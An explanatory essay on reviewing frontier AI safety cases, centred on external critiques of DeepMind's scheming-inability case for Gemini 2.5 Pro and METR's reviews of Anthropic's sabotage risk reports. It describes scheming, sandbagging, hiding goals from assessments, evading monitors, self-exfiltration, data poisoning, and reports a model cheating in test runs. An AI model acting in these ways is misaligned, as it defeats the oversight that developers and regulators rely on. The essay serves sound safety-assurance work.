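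In the other branch, DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, based on the model's performance on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

If H is severe harm through scheming, S is stealth and A is situational awareness, the argument runs:

- H requires both S and A.
- The model lacks S or lacks A.
- Therefore the model cannot bring about H.

This argument is logically valid, and if one set of tests turned out to be worthless, the other could still support the conclusion. The reviewers called the case unusually explicit about its structure and possible defeaters, and praised DeepMind for releasing the tests.

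### The decision and the claim

An argument strong enough for a research paper may be far too weak to justify releasing a model. Reviewers cannot tell how strong a safety case must be unless the developer says which decision it supports.

The reviewers could not tell from DeepMind's public documents whether the safety case had played a part in the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model card, a short document describing the model and its tests, cites the safety case. But a later version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, calls the company's approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers decided to judge the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which makes many of their findings look more serious than they would for a piece of research.

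The main claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", with "model X" and "deployment Y" as placeholders. The reviewers found gaps in every part of it.

- **Property.** The paper gives no threshold for severe harm. Elsewhere, DeepMind has said that society should decide where the threshold lies. The reviewers had to supply their own: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.
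- **System.** DeepMind did not say whether "model X" includes the memory, tools and supporting software that turn a language model into an agent. The reviewers sketched a system with eleven components, and DeepMind's tests covered only the language model itself.
- **Setting.** "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. The paper does not specify which teams would use the model or how anyone would oversee them.
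- **Duration.** DeepMind expected the case to hold for immediate successors within four months, but named no measurable change that would end it sooner. Meanwhile, its developers would be working to improve planning and awareness, which make a model more useful as well as better at scheming.

DeepMind is right that a company should not decide alone how much harm society will tolerate. But the company still has to state the figure it used for tolerable harm, because otherwise nobody could show that its safety claim was false.

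The wording also changes between the diagram and the text. In the text, DeepMind calls the model "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm "via scheming". The diagram omits both "almost certainly" and "via scheming", so its literal wording also covers accidents and misuse. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording on purpose, because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. If so, DeepMind would have to show that its oversight prevents severe harm by any route, which is much harder than showing that a model cannot scheme.

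Team members wrote down several of these gaps as doubts after a first reading, before any structured analysis. The reviewers noted that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. The European Commission could request such material under Article 91 of the AI Act and avoid months of work on an argument whose subject is unclear.

Scope matters even more to companies that build on someone else's model. In an August 2026 follow-up, Barrett and colleagues imagined a robotics company that wanted to rely on DeepMind's case when using a Gemini coding agent. The company's limit on losses was $10 million, a hundredth of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. It also could not buy Google's oversight along with the model. They could not make the case work for this company, so they changed the decision from deploying the agent to paying for more controls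 and evidence.

### Routes to harm and the rigour they require

Reviewers should work out how the system could cause harm before they study the developer's list, because reading the list first is likely to narrow what they think of. Barrett's team only partly managed this, because everyone on it had already read DeepMind's paper.

DeepMind described three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. It didn't record their causes and consequences in a structured way or argue that the list was complete. All three involve a model that deliberately deceives people. Such a list is weak because it may look varied when every item depends on the same ability, so a test for that ability appears to cover everything.

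Several of the routes the reviewers found need neither stealth nor situational awareness. In one, a researcher gives a test environment a privileged account and an open internet connection, and the agent sends out credentials and gains a foothold elsewhere. In another, a coding agent changes a cloud service's settings, a colleague approves the change, and the service fails for hospitals and airlines. The first route looked less hypothetical three months after the review appeared, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

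Routes that begin with an employee's mistake count against DeepMind's broad headline claim, but they don't refute the narrower claim about scheming. A bigger problem for the narrower claim is that a misaligned agent could pick up information about its surroundings from prompts and stored memory, then chain together steps that each look harmless. The deployment would then supply some of the awareness and stealth, so the model would need less of both than DeepMind assumed.

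The reviewers' list was also incomplete. When Barrett and colleagues later compared their safety case with British government guidance on insider threats, they noticed that they had not considered an AI that draws employees into wrongdoing, or one that helps a malicious person reach restricted data. Checking a list against a related field takes little effort, and a regulator could do it routinely.

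The routes to harm help determine how demanding the rest of the review should be. Car manufacturers classify a hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it, and whether anyone can control it. DeepMind offered no such classification, but the reviewers applied the same three factors. They rated severity as high and exposure as substantial, and they doubted that anyone could reliably control a model whose misbehaviour was covert by definition. In aviation or car-making, that combination would call for formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets, several kinds of evidence and independent assessment.

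A numerical target needs an explanation of where it came from. The follow-up set a target of 1 in 10,000 in its own safety case without deriving it, and listed the missing derivation as an open defeater.

The reviewers also wrote that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that testing from the outside cannot demonstrate this. If a tester runs *n* independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of one in a billion would therefore take about three billion such trials, all resembling real use.

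This standard only partly fits DeepMind's argument. A model that cannot do something will fail on every attempt, so a developer who has established inability does not need to observe billions of failures. But inability is hard to establish, and sixteen tasks provide little evidence of it.

### Checking each inference

Reviewers then check, at each step of the argument, whether the claim would follow if everything supporting it were true. In Barrett's team, two people each took one branch and then criticised each other's work.

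The easiest fault to spot is a missing step in the argument, which Feakins and colleagues also criticised in the cyber template. DeepMind placed its test materials directly beneath the claim that the tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming, without explaining why the materials support that claim.

The reviewers also objected that DeepMind's second branch requires showing only that the model lacks either stealth or situational awareness. They wanted DeepMind to show that it lacks both. They argued that a stealthy model without situational awareness could still do severe harm if someone put the relevant information in its prompt, and that a situationally aware model without stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight.

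The "or" is sound as long as severe harm requires both abilities. The reviewers' examples are objections to that premise. If either ability were enough on its own, DeepMind would have to rule out both. It had already tested for both, so it could easily revise the written argument, but the argument would lose its redundancy because a failure in either set of tests would leave the conclusion unsupported.

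That redundancy may be smaller than it looks. Suppose DeepMind has a one in ten chance of being wrong about stealth and the same chance of being wrong about awareness. If the errors are independent, it will be wrong about both one time in a hundred. If a single flaw would spoil both sets of tests, the chance of both errors could be as high as one in ten. Barrett and colleagues listed this shared dependence on one kind of test as a high-severity defeater.

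Citations need checking as well. DeepMind cited two sources as evidence of "expert consensus" that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. The reviewers read both and found support for the idea that deliberate scheming takes some awareness, but nothing to establish "basic" awareness as the minimum. One of the sources also discusses alignment failures that require no awareness.

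#### The premise about human oversight

DeepMind's demand for top human-level stealth depends on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It labelled the evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI agents with employees. They answered with two counterexamples:

- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more.
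- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital put faulty code into service. It sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the losses exceeded $460 million.

Neither failure required a skilled saboteur. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike's failure meets that threshold and contradicts the premise as DeepMind worded it.

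DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate harm. That would be a limited defense, because a saboteur could imitate an accident. If a faulty update can pass review as an honest mistake, so can one planted on purpose. The saboteur would need to know the system well enough to choose the right mistake, but wouldn't need great skill at hiding.

The Société Générale case, which the reviewers mention only briefly, is a closer match for deliberate harm. A trader at the French bank hid unauthorised positions from its controls, and in 2008 the bank lost €4.9 billion. DeepMind might answer that this trader was unusually skilled at concealment, which would fit its premise. Still, although these cases don't show that Google's oversight would fail, they mean that a general appeal to oversight is no longer enough, and DeepMind would need evidence about the controls on its own agents.

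The premise also makes it doubtful that this is an inability argument. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) distinguishes "scheming inability", where a model lacks the awareness or reasoning to scheme, from "harm inability", where it could not cause an unacceptable outcome even if nobody tried to stop it. DeepMind's stealth requirement assumes that people are trying to stop the model. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the case was arguably a control case, which is safe to rely on only where the same controls are in place.

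### Listing the defeaters

Safety engineers distinguish two main kinds of defeater (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, 2021). A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the support for it is good enough. CrowdStrike's failure rebuts the premise about oversight. The narrowness of the tests undercuts the claim that the model lacks awareness, though the claim may still be true.

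Once reviewers have listed the defeaters, the developer must refute each one or change the argument or the system to overcome it, according to the account of Assurance 2.0 in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). A case is incomplete until the developer has dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. If the system is already in use, addressing the most threatening defeaters early shortens the time people are exposed to a danger nobody has noticed.

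The reviewers published a list of 20 defeaters for DeepMind's case, ten of which came from DeepMind itself. For example, DeepMind had openly acknowledged that an AI may act faster than its overseers, that economic pressure may weaken oversight, and that its own human baselines were few and noisy.

But DeepMind then asserted that its case would hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why they were acceptable. Developers who handle this step poorly typically name a defeater without addressing it. This can make a case look more robust than it is, since readers may assume that a developer who knows about a problem has dealt with it. Barrett and colleagues suggest checking whether a developer admits doubts about parts of a case but draws an overall conclusion that doesn't reflect them. That describes DeepMind's case fairly well.

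A long list of defeaters is hard to use unless reviewers grade it. In their follow-up, Barrett and colleagues recorded the status and severity of 18 defeaters. Severity depended on the argument around each one. For example, a model that recognises a test could hide an ability. They rated this as high severity for an inability argument, but it did not apply to the branches of the case that relied on monitoring and restrictions.

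### Building and testing counter-cases

A counter-case combines defeaters into a structured argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. The reviewer does not have to show that the system is dangerous. Counter-cases fail most often when they list doubts without identifying which step in the developer's argument those doubts undermine.

DeepMind's argument is hard to refute because of its "or": the conclusion stands as long as the model lacks at least one ability necessary for severe harm. Barrett's team built three counter-cases, which need testing against that condition.

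In the counter-case on human oversight, the reviewers dispute the assumption that oversight of AI agents will work at least as well as oversight of employees. They point out that DeepMind never explained how the oversight would work in practice, such as who can stop an agent and how quickly. AI agents can produce more work than people can check, and many copies of a model may share the same fault. Human overseers also get tired, trust automated systems too readily and can be manipulated. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without detection.

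This counter-case is the strongest of the three. DeepMind had little evidence for the assumption and had listed several of the objections itself. The counter-case removes the reason to think a model would need top human-level stealth. It does not defeat the conclusion on its own, however, because a model with enough stealth might still lack the necessary situational awareness.

**Reliance on test results.** Here the reviewers set out six objections and say that any one of them, if strong enough, would undermine DeepMind's claim:

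- the model may have been sandbagging;
- nine of the eleven awareness tests check much the same thing, which is whether the model realises that it must edit a configuration file to finish a task;
- only two of the five stealth tests provide meaningful support;
- testing a model from the outside cannot give enough assurance for severe harms;
- the awareness tests record what a model did, and cannot separate a model that is unaware from one that chose not to act;
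- DeepMind never argued that behavioural tests are sufficient by themselves.

If either the awareness tests or the stealth tests are too narrow, DeepMind can still rely on the other set. A single objection could defeat the argument only if it affected both sets, as sandbagging would. The reviewers therefore overstate their case when they say that one objection is enough.

The counter-cases about oversight and tests succeed in combination. Without the assumption about oversight, DeepMind can no longer say how much stealth is too much, so the safety case depends entirely on showing that the model lacks awareness. The evidence for that comes mostly from one kind of task, tried in single sessions, but a deployed agent could accumulate information over many sessions. These problems are enough to reject the claim that the model "could not" cause severe harm. DeepMind could still make the weaker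 claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these abilities in the settings it tested.

The last counter-case is that tests of a model cannot justify deployment without evidence about the organisation that runs it. The reviewers want to know how DeepMind controls changes between versions, protects its tests from tampering, gives someone authority to stop a deployment, and ensures that its safety staff are competent. Other safety-critical industries expect all of this.

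This is a convincing account of what a deployment decision requires, but it is the weakest of the three criticisms of DeepMind's argument. DeepMind may have had good procedures that it did not describe in a paper about model tests, so their absence from the paper is a reason to ask for them, not to think they don't exist. The point about version control does apply directly, because DeepMind extended its conclusion to successor models it had not yet tested.

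### DeepMind's side

The best defence of DeepMind is that it may have published a research contribution, which the reviewers then judged as if it were meant to justify deployment. The unspecified "deployment Y" would then be a blank for later users to fill in, and the list of unresolved defeaters would be an agenda for further work. The reviewers acknowledged this possibility, and also said that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field and are not peculiar to DeepMind.

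The defence is weaker where DeepMind used the results to reassure the public. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on the model family, presents tests for deceptive behaviour as evidence that the risk of severe harm is low, because the models have "limited situational awareness capabilities". This claim about actual products is more cautious than "could not", but it relies on the finding about situational awareness, for which the evidence was narrow.

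The same report also includes evidence independent of DeepMind's own tests, from an outside group that examined a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The group found the model about as capable of scheming as other models, but judged it not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm when it did scheme. This is closer to a harm inability argument, and it does not rely on the premise about oversight. A stronger safety case might have used it as a separate branch of the argument.

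The reviewers do not report any comments from DeepMind on their draft. DeepMind had claimed that its conclusion would hold for four months, but the review came out almost a year after the paper. A single round of review took the reviewers three months, nearly as long as that period. A full-time team could work faster, but a regulator that wants to influence a release would need the argument well before the release date.

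DeepMind's openness made the criticism possible, and the reviewers worried that publishing it might discourage other companies from disclosing their safety cases. Regulators could make this worse by marking a case down for each defeater its developer discloses. A developer who admits to ten would then do worse than one who admits to none, although the second developer's case may be no better. A fairer approach would give developers credit for each defeater they find and judge the case on how well they resolve them.

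### Using language models to find defeaters

Four person-months is a lot of work for one safety case. Older software tools mostly check structure, such as whether every chain of claims ends in evidence, according to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025). Language models can suggest objections to the content, which might shorten the search.

In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 individual claims from two safety cases and asked it to find defeaters. One case covered the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from its own beam, and the other covered a drone's battery. The model fully matched more than half of the defeaters that human analysts had found and missed fewer than 15%. It also suggested five useful new defeaters for the drone case, including a flight in which the drone repeatedly has to dodge interference,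 such as attacking birds.

GPT-3.5 did worst on defeaters that challenge an unstated assumption. For example, one of the collider claims rests on the assumption that a particular 10 MHz signal is the right one to monitor. An analyst had raised this objection, but GPT-3.5 did not. This is a serious limitation for AI safety cases, because the most damaging objections to DeepMind's argument concerned its assumptions about oversight and deployment.

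Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, doubt that such results carry over to real safety cases. The two NASA researchers surveyed 14 works and concluded that none had shown that language models are effective at writing safety arguments or finding defeaters. The test examples were small and already published, so the answers might have been in the models' training data. Nobody had compared the models with a simple alternative, such as giving human reviewers a checklist of common defeaters. Graydon and Lehman also warned that checking a model's objections is a different task from thinking of one's own, and that nobody knows how well people do the checking.

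Experts do seem to find it hard to judge machine-written defeaters. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two safety experts' ratings of 171 of them. The experts had scored how well each one identified a flaw, located it and explained why it mattered. The study measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

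Here *p*ₒ is how often the raters agreed and *p*ₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For explanations of flaws in a car's cruise control, the experts agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%, when about 57% was expected by chance. Kappa was therefore about −0.02, and the highest value for any component was only 0.44. Kappa was low partly because both experts gave most explanations the top mark, which makes chance agreement high, but they also disagreed on almost half of the defeaters.

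Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to rate defeaters, using the ones the experts had agreed on. Its ratings were more consistent than the experts' ratings were with each other, but software that learns from clear cases may still be wrong about the disputed ones, where a reviewer most needs help.

Language models have also reviewed whole safety cases. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had four models produce 960 reviews of four cases written in Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used alternative to CAE. With detailed instructions, the models often gave specific and useful comments. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, flagged an unsupported claim that a medical pump would not overdose patients. But all four models sometimes invented parts of a case or missed obvious duplicates, and their scores agreed about as often as they would by chance. Yu and colleagues concluded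 that human reviewers were still necessary.

These studies all used models from early 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably find more defeaters and invent fewer. Their reviews would still be hard to score, though. The cases that Yu and colleagues used had no agreed list of faults, so a co-author had to judge the reviews by hand. Safety cases with planted flaws would give reviews known faults to be scored against and allow a fair comparison between models, checklists and unaided experts.

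For now, reviewers can reasonably use a language model to generate objections if they write their own list first and judge each of the model's objections themselves. The model should preferably not be the one under review. Barrett and colleagues warn that an AI agent working inside an organisation could influence the assurance process, for example by making a safety case too complex for the decision-maker to understand.

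## Weighing evidence and grading claims

A safety case can be logically valid and still fail because its evidence is weak. After checking the logic, reviewers have to judge how strongly each test result, survey or record supports the claim it is meant to support. Some express this judgment as a probability and others as a verbal grade, and safety engineers disagree about how far to trust the probabilities.

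### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

LR = P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)

Here *C* is the claim, *E* is the evidence, and P(*E* | *C*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and makes no difference if the ratio is 1.

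Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and the model fails a set of tests of that skill. Suppose also that an incapable model would fail the tests 90% of the time and pass otherwise by luck, while a capable model would fail 30% of the time because the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.3 = 3.

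The reviewer multiplies the odds they would have given before seeing the evidence by this ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR

A reviewer who thought the claim equally likely to be true or false started with odds of 1 to 1. The failed tests raise those odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A more sceptical reviewer who started at a probability of 10% would reach only 25%.

Reviewers should spend most of their time on the ways a capable model could have failed, because lowering the 30% can change the result more than raising the 90%. If the testers put more effort into elicitation (getting the model to show the most it can do) and halve the 30% to 15%, the ratio doubles to 6 and the probability rises from 75% to 86%. Raising the 90% to 100% would increase the probability only to 77%.

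A claim can also have a high final probability when the evidence for it is weak. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies measures from Bloomfield and Rushby, who judge evidence by how far it moves a reviewer's belief. One measure is the difference P(*C* | *E*) − P(*C*), which is 0.25 for the reviewer who went from 50% to 75%. For a reviewer who was already 95% sure, the same tests raise the probability to about 98%, a difference of 0.03. Anyone who saw only the 98% might attribute to the tests confidence that the reviewer already had.

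### Counting overlapping tests

Developers usually submit many tests. Multiplying all their ratios together is correct only if a capable model's failures on different tests would have separate causes.

Suppose the testers in the example add a second test with the same figures. If a capable model would fail the two tests for unrelated reasons, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 = 9, and a reviewer who started at even odds should now be 90% confident that the model is incapable. But if the testers used the same poor tools both times, a capable model that failed the first test because of the tools will fail the second too, as an incapable model probably will. The second failure then has a ratio of about 1, and the reviewer should stay at roughly 75%.

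The general rule for a second piece of evidence is:

P(*C* | *E*₁ and *E*₂) / P(*C* | *E*₁) = P(*E*₂ | *C* and *E*₁) / P(*E*₂ | *E*₁)

New evidence raises the probability of a claim most when it would be expected if the claim were true but surprising otherwise. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives the example of a developer that watches for new kinds of cyberattack by scanning dark web chat groups and by sharing intelligence with other companies' security teams. The value of using both methods depends on how often one catches an attack that the other misses.

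DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness show how large the error from treating overlapping tests as independent can be. The tests overlap so much that Barrett's team counted only about three distinct ones. With the illustrative likelihood ratio of 3 for each test, three independent tests would raise the probability of a claim from 50% to 96%, while eleven would raise it above 99.999%. DeepMind did not publish such a calculation, but a reader who hears that a model failed eleven tests may reason in a similar way.

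### How the DeepMind reviewers weighed the tests

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, two members of the private review team assessed both sets of tests by asking three questions:

- **Proxy validity:** do the tests reasonably represent the ability in question?
- **Performance:** do the results robustly show that the model did badly on them?
- **Transfer:** how far do the results support the claim that the model lacks the ability in real deployment?

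They graded the answers on a five-step scale, from strong confirmation through moderate, weak and neutral to disconfirmation.

| | Stealth tests | Situational awareness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy validity | Moderate | Weak |
| Performance | Moderate | Moderate |
| Transfer | Weak | Weak |

Most of the support for the stealth claim came from two tests. In one, the model had to spot an opportunity for subversion, delete the traces and complete the cover-up undetected. In the other, it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system would miss it. A model with the stealth of the most skilled humans should have done much better on both than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Two other tests added less because they also measured other skills. A model could fail the test of long-term strategic rule-breaking through poor planning, and the test of sabotaging people's decisions partly measured persuasion.

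The awareness results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model does not reliably find and remove the obstacles in these tests. They only weakly supported the claim DeepMind needed, that the model lacks the basic awareness that would matter in deployment.

The same failures support the narrow claim more than the broad one because they would be more surprising if the narrow claim were false. Suppose, as before, that the failures are 90% likely if either claim is true. If the narrow claim is false, the model can do these tasks reliably, and the chance that it would still fail for some incidental reason might be 30%. If the broad claim is false, the model may gain awareness gradually, from memory built up over many sessions. Such a model might fail single-session tests 75% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 3 for the narrow claim but only 1.2 for the broad one. Starting from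 even odds, a ratio of 1.2 raises the probability of the broad claim to just 55%.

These figures are invented, and the reviewers declined to give real ones. They thought the necessary probabilities were highly subjective and the tests too interdependent to combine. They also said the main disagreements were over whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results carried over to deployment. A more precise total would not settle either question. The two members found the exercise useful because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but did not find its outputs directly useful.

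Those are good reasons not to publish a single combined figure, but weaker reasons to avoid numbers altogether, since choosing "moderate" over "weak" takes the same subjective judgement. Two reviewers could agree on "moderate" while one has a ratio of 2 in mind and the other a ratio of 10. They would discover the disagreement if each wrote down a rough range and the rival explanation behind it.

### The dispute over quantified confidence

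Some safety engineers want to calculate confidence in a whole safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* says this would let a developer see which doubts matter most, compare different arguments for the same claim, and know when it has done enough work. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the standards for rigour in aviation and car-making, so developers decide for themselves how much work is enough.

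The same paper examines a small fragment of the cyber template with seven components, all of which must be true. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, a reviewer must be about 99.3% confident in each component, because 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. Adding the seven doubts of 0.7% gives nearly the same result, a total doubt of 4.9%. With 90% confidence in each component, confidence in the conclusion would fall to 48%. A full safety case has many more components, which makes high confidence harder to reach, though a developer can reduce this difficulty by supporting important claims with several independent arguments.

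Someone also has to supply the starting probabilities. The paper tested a panel of 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, playing experts such as economists and policy analysts. Each copy gave a probability, read a summary of the others' answers and revised its own, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel's probabilities were less extreme and better calibrated than those of a human forecasting community. (Forecasters are well calibrated if, say, the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) A reviewer can rerun this procedure, which is hard to do with a panel of people. But 50 copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement has the same problem as overlapping tests. Good results on general forecasting questions are also weak evidence that the panel can judge claims about AI safety.

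Critics doubt that the calculations can be trusted even with good inputs. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for quantifying confidence, as Bloomfield and Rushby report in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Five used Bayesian networks, which pass probabilities up through a diagram of the argument. Five used Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar, which lets an assessor assign part of their belief to "don't know". Graydon and Holloway altered the proposals' own examples and got implausible results from all 12. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), they concluded that such methods "require further validation" before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system is safe to put into service.

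Bloomfield and Rushby chose a simpler calculation. They first require the argument to be logically valid. If the claims that evidence supports directly are independent, they then multiply the confidence in each of them to get the confidence in the main claim. They also allow verbal levels, but these need their own multiplication rules. For example, they suggest that 15 to 25 claims with "high" confidence might combine to give only "medium", so small doubts still accumulate when a reviewer uses words instead of numbers.

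Another objection to quantifying confidence is the effort it takes. In a full Bayesian network, a claim that depends on five yes-or-no sub-claims needs 32 conditional probabilities, one for each combination of answers. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) uses a model to estimate how this effort grows with the size of the argument for Bayesian networks, Dempster-Shafer theory and a newer method called Certus. Certus required the most complex decisions in the worst case but less effort than the other two on average. This may make quantification more practical, but it does not answer Graydon and Holloway's question about whether the results are right.

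Reviewers may also confuse their confidence in an argument with the probability the argument arrives at. Suppose a developer argues that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million, and a reviewer is 95% confident in that argument. The reviewer's own estimate should be much higher, because the argument may be wrong. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100 when the argument is wrong, the 5% doubt alone contributes 1 in 2,000, or 500 times the developer's figure.

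On present evidence, the critics are right that a regulator should not use a calculated confidence score as a pass mark. A developer could reach the required score by adjusting inputs that nobody can check. Numbers are more useful within a review, where reviewers can use them to check whether a conclusion depends on one doubtful assumption or whether a fifth similar test would add almost nothing.

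### METR's three marks

METR, a non-profit reviewer without legal powers, grades claims in words. It examined Anthropic's risk reports by agreement with the company. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) assessed the argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, by which Anthropic means autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

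METR gives each major claim three marks:

- **Analytical rigour:** does the reasoning support the claim, and is Anthropic as certain as the evidence allows?
- **Adequacy of information:** does Anthropic present its evidence clearly, or leave gaps that it could easily fill?
- **Agreement:** does METR believe the claim, based on the report or on other evidence?

METR also grades each problem it finds. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the main conclusion. A critical issue is severe enough that METR would probably reject the conclusion. METR found no critical issues in its 2025 review or its 2026 reviews.

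Separating rigour from agreement, and the weight of evidence from final confidence, is useful because a reviewer can strongly believe a claim for their own reasons even when the developer's argument adds little support for it.

METR also checked some of the facts behind the 2025 report by sending Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not rewarded the model for making its written reasoning look harmless. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but managed to interview only one. By the final version, the number of issues METR listed had fallen from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and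 3 significant.

### The March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic sent METR a sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 11 February 2026 and a revised version on 3 March. METR reviewed both versions under the title *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It recommends the review of the February version because that review covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

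The report considers eight routes by which the model could prepare the way for a catastrophe:

1. widespread sandbagging on safety research;
2. targeted sabotage of particular safety research;
3. hidden weaknesses in code that would help future misaligned models;
4. poisoning the training data of future models;
5. escaping from Anthropic and operating independently;
6. running inside Anthropic without authorisation;
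7. sabotaging research at other AI developers;
8. sabotaging decisions in major governments.

METR judged the information sufficient for all eight and fully agreed that five contributed little risk. For widespread sandbagging, data poisoning and government decisions, it found significant issues with the reasoning and only "mostly" agreed. Anthropic's argument on all three relied heavily on its alignment assessment, tests and investigations meant to reveal whether the model has harmful goals.

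Anthropic also made four general claims. METR gave them these marks in the March version:

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
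| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |
| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under current safeguards | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

The "Uncertain" matters more than a single mark might suggest. METR agreed that the assessment found no dangerous goals, but that finding is evidence of safety only if a model with dangerous goals would probably have failed. If such a model could pass by hiding its goals, a clean result is almost as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

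METR was doubtful mainly because it thought the model could probably recognise artificial test scenarios, and because it knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. In METR's own tests, for example, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs, compared with 5 for its predecessor, although METR had not used the same equipment or checks for both. This shows that the assessment can miss misbehaviour, but it doesn't prove that the model has dangerous goals.

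METR still agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". METR would have been less confident without evidence from outside the report, namely that the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is strong evidence that the model doesn't misbehave often, but much weaker evidence that it isn't waiting for a rare opportunity.

#### Private answers and redactions

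Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and some answers changed the grades. METR had originally found a significant issue with the information about whether the training tasks rewarded power-seeking. Anthropic then shared more results from its automated scan of those tasks. It disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of them, and that people had checked these and found they looked no worse than the rest. METR downgraded the issue to minor.

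In another answer, Anthropic told METR that its tests of the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the true score was probably lower than the reported one. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

METR read all five redacted passages in the report. It judged whether Anthropic's stated reason for each redaction was accurate, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether the redacted text affected any of METR's disagreements. Anthropic had labelled four passages as intellectual property, but METR considered one of these commercially sensitive instead. Anthropic had labelled the fifth as a public safety matter, and METR thought it also concerned operational security.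 METR accepted all five redactions but thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside.

Readers have to trust METR on much of this because they cannot see the private answers. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of METR's review. It did not use that right, and the only changes it obtained made the description of one minor issue reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR wants to limit this right to redactions in future. The European Commission could request similar answers under Article 91 of the AI Act, backed by the threat of a fine.

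Anthropic's revisions between February and March also led METR to drop two significant and six minor issues. METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim about training. Opus 4.6 was publicly available throughout, so the higher rating reflects a stronger argument rather than any change in the model's safety.

### The survey of 16 employees

In May 2026, METR assessed a different argument from Anthropic, about the risk that AI could automate research and development and so speed up progress towards catastrophic technologies. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it.

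Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so these tests could no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its supporting software, the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Three respondents at first thought this likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted these five again and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

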